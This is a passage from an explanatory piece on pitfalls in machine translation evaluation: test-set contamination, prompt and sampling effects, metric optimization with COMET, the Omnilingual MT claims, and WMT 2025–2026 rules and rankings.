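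On languages with abundant data, systems covering many languages did not clearly outperform those built for a single direction. NLLB-200 scored 33.0 BLEU on WMT14 English to German. The 2018 back-translation system, which handled only that direction, had scored 33.8 on detokenized text and 35.0 on tokenized text.

### Test sentences in the training data

Language models learn from large collections of web text, which may include old test sets. The sentences and references of newstest2014 have been public for more than a decade. A model that has memorized some of the references can reproduce them, and its score will then overstate how well it translates new text.

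A little memorization is enough to produce a small gap. Take the system from the earlier BLEU calculation, which scores 27.8 because 60, 34, 21 and 14 percent of its sequences of one to four tokens match the reference. Suppose it now reproduces the references for a share f of the test sentences, and that these are otherwise typical. Each matching share p becomes

p + f × (1 − p).

If f is 1 percent, or 30 of 3,000 sentences, the four shares rise to 60.4, 34.7, 21.8 and 14.9 percent, and the score rises to 28.7. Ten memorized sentences would raise the score by 0.3. The share for the longest sequences rises most in relative terms, because the system had matched few of them before.

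Developers can remove test sentences from the data before training. Costa-jussà and colleagues did this for FLORES, WMT and IWSLT. They computed a hash, a short code derived from a sentence's characters, for each training and test sentence and discarded the training sentences that matched. This takes little enough computation to use on billions of sentences. But changing one character changes the whole hash, so the filter can miss a copy with different quotation marks unless the program standardizes the text first. The filter also can't detect a paraphrase, or a news story that appears elsewhere in both languages.

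Readers can't check for contamination if developers keep their training data private. A low score on a new test set doesn't prove contamination, since the new sentences may be harder. The evidence is better if one system's score drops much more than its rivals' scores between the old test set and a new one of the same kind.

### Prompts and sampling

A conventional translation network receives only the source sentence and perhaps a language code. Researchers who test a general language model also write a prompt, decide whether to include sample translations, and choose how each token is selected. Each of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same.

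Some language models add a remark before the translation, such as "Here is the translation:". Suppose the system that scores 27.8 writes sentences of 20 tokens, and each remark adds six tokens that match nothing in the reference. If the remark appears in every output, BLEU falls to 21.0. If it appears in one output out of 20, BLEU falls by about 0.4. Prompting for the translation alone, or deleting the remark with a script, would recover those points. According to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, one paper at the 2026 WMT conference introduced a benchmark for extracting clean translations from language models' output, and another tested for refusals and unwanted extra text.

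A prompt can also change the translation itself. English "you" can become the formal "Sie" or the informal "du" in German, and the verb often changes too. A prompt that asks for formal language will raise BLEU if the reference is formal and lower it if the reference is informal, even when the formal and informal translations are both correct.

Sampling adds variation between runs. Instead of always choosing the most probable token, many programs draw one at random, with a setting called temperature, T, that changes the probabilities to

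pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …).

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the program picks the less likely one 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 21 percent at 0.3, and almost never as the temperature approaches zero. The same model can therefore produce different translations and scores on each run, so authors who sample need to repeat the decoding, which takes much less computation than repeating the training, and report the spread of scores. Authors who try several prompts and report only the best score gain the same kind of advantage as those who report the best of several seeds.

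*Déjà Vu* (2025) argues that evaluations of multilingual language models still do not follow several principles well established in translation research. It offers developers a checklist for applying them. Marie and colleagues found in their survey that translation researchers often neglected such principles themselves.

### Optimizing for the metric

Developers can use neural metrics such as COMET to build a system and later to evaluate it. They can generate several translations of each sentence, score them with a quality-estimation model, which needs no reference translation, and keep the highest-scoring one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead uses a metric to compare each candidate with the others and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. Developers can also use the metric as a reward during training.

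The metric then rises faster than the quality, because the program selects for the metric's errors along with its correct judgments. Suppose a candidate's metric score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. If r is the correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same sentence, choosing by the metric gives

average gain in quality = r² × average gain in the metric.

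With eight candidates whose metric scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen one scores 2.8 points above average. If r is 0.5, only 0.7 points of that difference reflect better quality.

Evaluating with a different metric helps only if its errors are different. Many neural metrics are trained on the same WMT human ratings, so they may favor the same translations. In the example, if a second metric is equally accurate and shares half of the first metric's error variance, its score would rise by 1.8 points, more than twice the gain in quality. A gain of 0.56 COMET points normally corresponds to about 80 percent agreement with human preferences, but that threshold was estimated from ordinary systems, so the same gain is weaker evidence when a system uses COMET to select its translations.

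*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that used quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. These methods may still improve the translations, so a high rank may be deserved, but the metrics can't show how much of a system's lead comes from better translation.

### A claim covering 1,600 languages

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta's successor to NLLB-200. It claims state-of-the-art results for most of 1,600 languages and reports that these are often the first results of any kind. Any working system sets the record for a language that no earlier system supported, so for those languages the claim is stronger evidence of coverage than of quality.

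The number of languages depends on what the system has to do:

| Ability or test | Languages |
|---|---|
| Translating from the language with "non-trivial performance" | 1,600 |
| Translating into the language with "non-trivial performance" | about 1,200 |
| Understanding the language "sufficiently well" | more than 400 |
| Coverage of BOUQuET, the team's new general test set | 275 |

For most of the 1,600 languages, the evidence comes from the Bible, which is often the only sizeable text available in translation. The team set aside part of it for testing and translated from English into 1,560 languages. Baseline language models could often interpret the less-supported languages but failed to write them. The team evaluated the baselines on the same text, so this comparison doesn't rely on scores copied from other papers. But Bible translations are a common source of training data for small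 languages, and unseen verses share names, style and vocabulary with the rest of the book. A good score on them doesn't show that a system can translate a news report or a medical leaflet.

The team used chrF, Google's neural metric MetricX, and BLASER 3, a metric it built to estimate quality without a reference. BLASER 3 and one of the two translation systems both use OmniSONAR to represent the meaning of sentences. If OmniSONAR represents two different words in a small language as equivalent, the system may confuse them and the metric may not detect the error. Alastruey and colleagues report that BLASER 3 agrees with human judgments better than earlier metrics do. This is reassuring for the 161 translation directions in their collection of human ratings, but the collection doesn't cover most of the 1,600 languages.

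The team also reports that its models with 1 to 8 billion weights match or exceed a language model with 70 billion, and suggests that specialization may improve translation more reliably than size. That comparison supports choosing the smaller models for translation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, because the smaller models received additional multilingual training data and an expanded vocabulary. As Oh argued in *Position*, benchmark averages often can't support the broad claims that authors base on them.

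### The WMT evaluation as a controlled comparison

The yearly WMT evaluation avoids many problems of comparing scores across papers, because every team translates the same new documents at the same time. Under the rules of WMT (2026), the organizers released the test documents on 18 June and collected the translations by 2 July. They also gathered output from online services and popular language models. Nobody had to copy scores from other papers, and anyone with two systems' translations can compare them with a paired test.

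The short deadline also prevents teams from spending years choosing methods that happen to suit the new test sentences, but they can still tune on test sets from earlier years. Contamination is less likely too, although a document that was online before the evaluation may be in a model's training data.

WMT bases its official ranking on human ratings. It traditionally puts systems in the same cluster when the ratings don't separate them reliably, so a lead of a fraction of a point doesn't automatically make one system the winner. For 2026, the organizers planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones, using a sampling method to keep this affordable. If they received extremely many entries, they could also drop the weakest systems from the unconstrained track.

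WMT places few limits on how systems are built. The 2026 rules no longer restrict training data, even in the constrained track. A constrained system must have fewer than 20 billion weights, and its developers must release them, but they may use a larger model to build it, for example as a teacher. The size limit counts all the weights in an ensemble or a mixture-of-experts model, including those the latter doesn't use for a given word. It therefore limits the memory a system needs but not the computation used to train it.

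WMT calls Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, the top constrained system of 2025, which means that it beat the other systems in the constrained track. Systems such as GPT compete in the unconstrained track, so this ranking doesn't imply that Hunyuan translated better than they did. It also doesn't show which part of Hunyuan's training produced the result.

It is even harder to tell which component is responsible for a result in the 2026 entries. The programme includes a team of language-model agents from Samsung, an "agentic ensemble-and-postcheck system" called Wayfinder, and a Yandex entry that adapted a model with 235 billion weights and trained one with 8 billion to imitate it. If Wayfinder beats a single network, the cause could be a better underlying model, the combination of several models or the final check. To find out, its developers would have to remove one part at a time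 and translate the documents again.

Prompts also remain partly uncontrolled. In 2026, WMT gave all systems the same task by attaching instructions to each sample, such as a glossary or a request for formal language, and counted failure to follow them as a translation error. But teams can still write their own prompts around these instructions, and they have more reason to tune prompts for their own system than the organizers have to tune them for each language model they add.

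### Automatic and human rankings

WMT released its automatic ranking for 2025 in August, mainly to help teams write their papers, and stressed that the human ranking would replace it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, but people judged only half of the pairs. For the other half, no human ranking exists to correct any bias in the metrics. A claim to have finished first at WMT25 can therefore rest on human judgment for only half of the pairs, and a count of first places across all 30 mixes human and automatic rankings.

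For 2026, the organizers decided to stop publishing a preliminary automatic ranking and to stop using automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. The second change matters because a wrongly dropped system would never get the human evaluation that could reveal the mistake.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranks the systems with a new automatic metric, shows why metrics still need this check. As one might expect, Wayfinder, another entry called Lumen, and GPT 5.5 come near the top, and small open models near the bottom. Surprisingly, translations that people wrote from scratch placed between 8th and 20th in seven language pairs, with an average rank of 13.3, while those that people made by correcting machine output placed first or second in all six pairs where they appeared.

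Correcting a draft may produce better translations than translating from scratch, but the metric may also favor wording that resembles machine translation, which corrected drafts tend to keep. Removing one step of the metric changed the scores of about 10 percent of the translations without reversing the order of any two systems. This stability doesn't settle the question, because a consistent bias would be just as stable. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

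How a reference is produced affects BLEU and other metrics that need one. In 2026, WMT encouraged its translators to correct machine output when they prepared the references, and planned to provide no human reference for many language pairs. A corrected draft keeps some of the original system's wording, so that system and others with similar output can match more of the reference without translating better.
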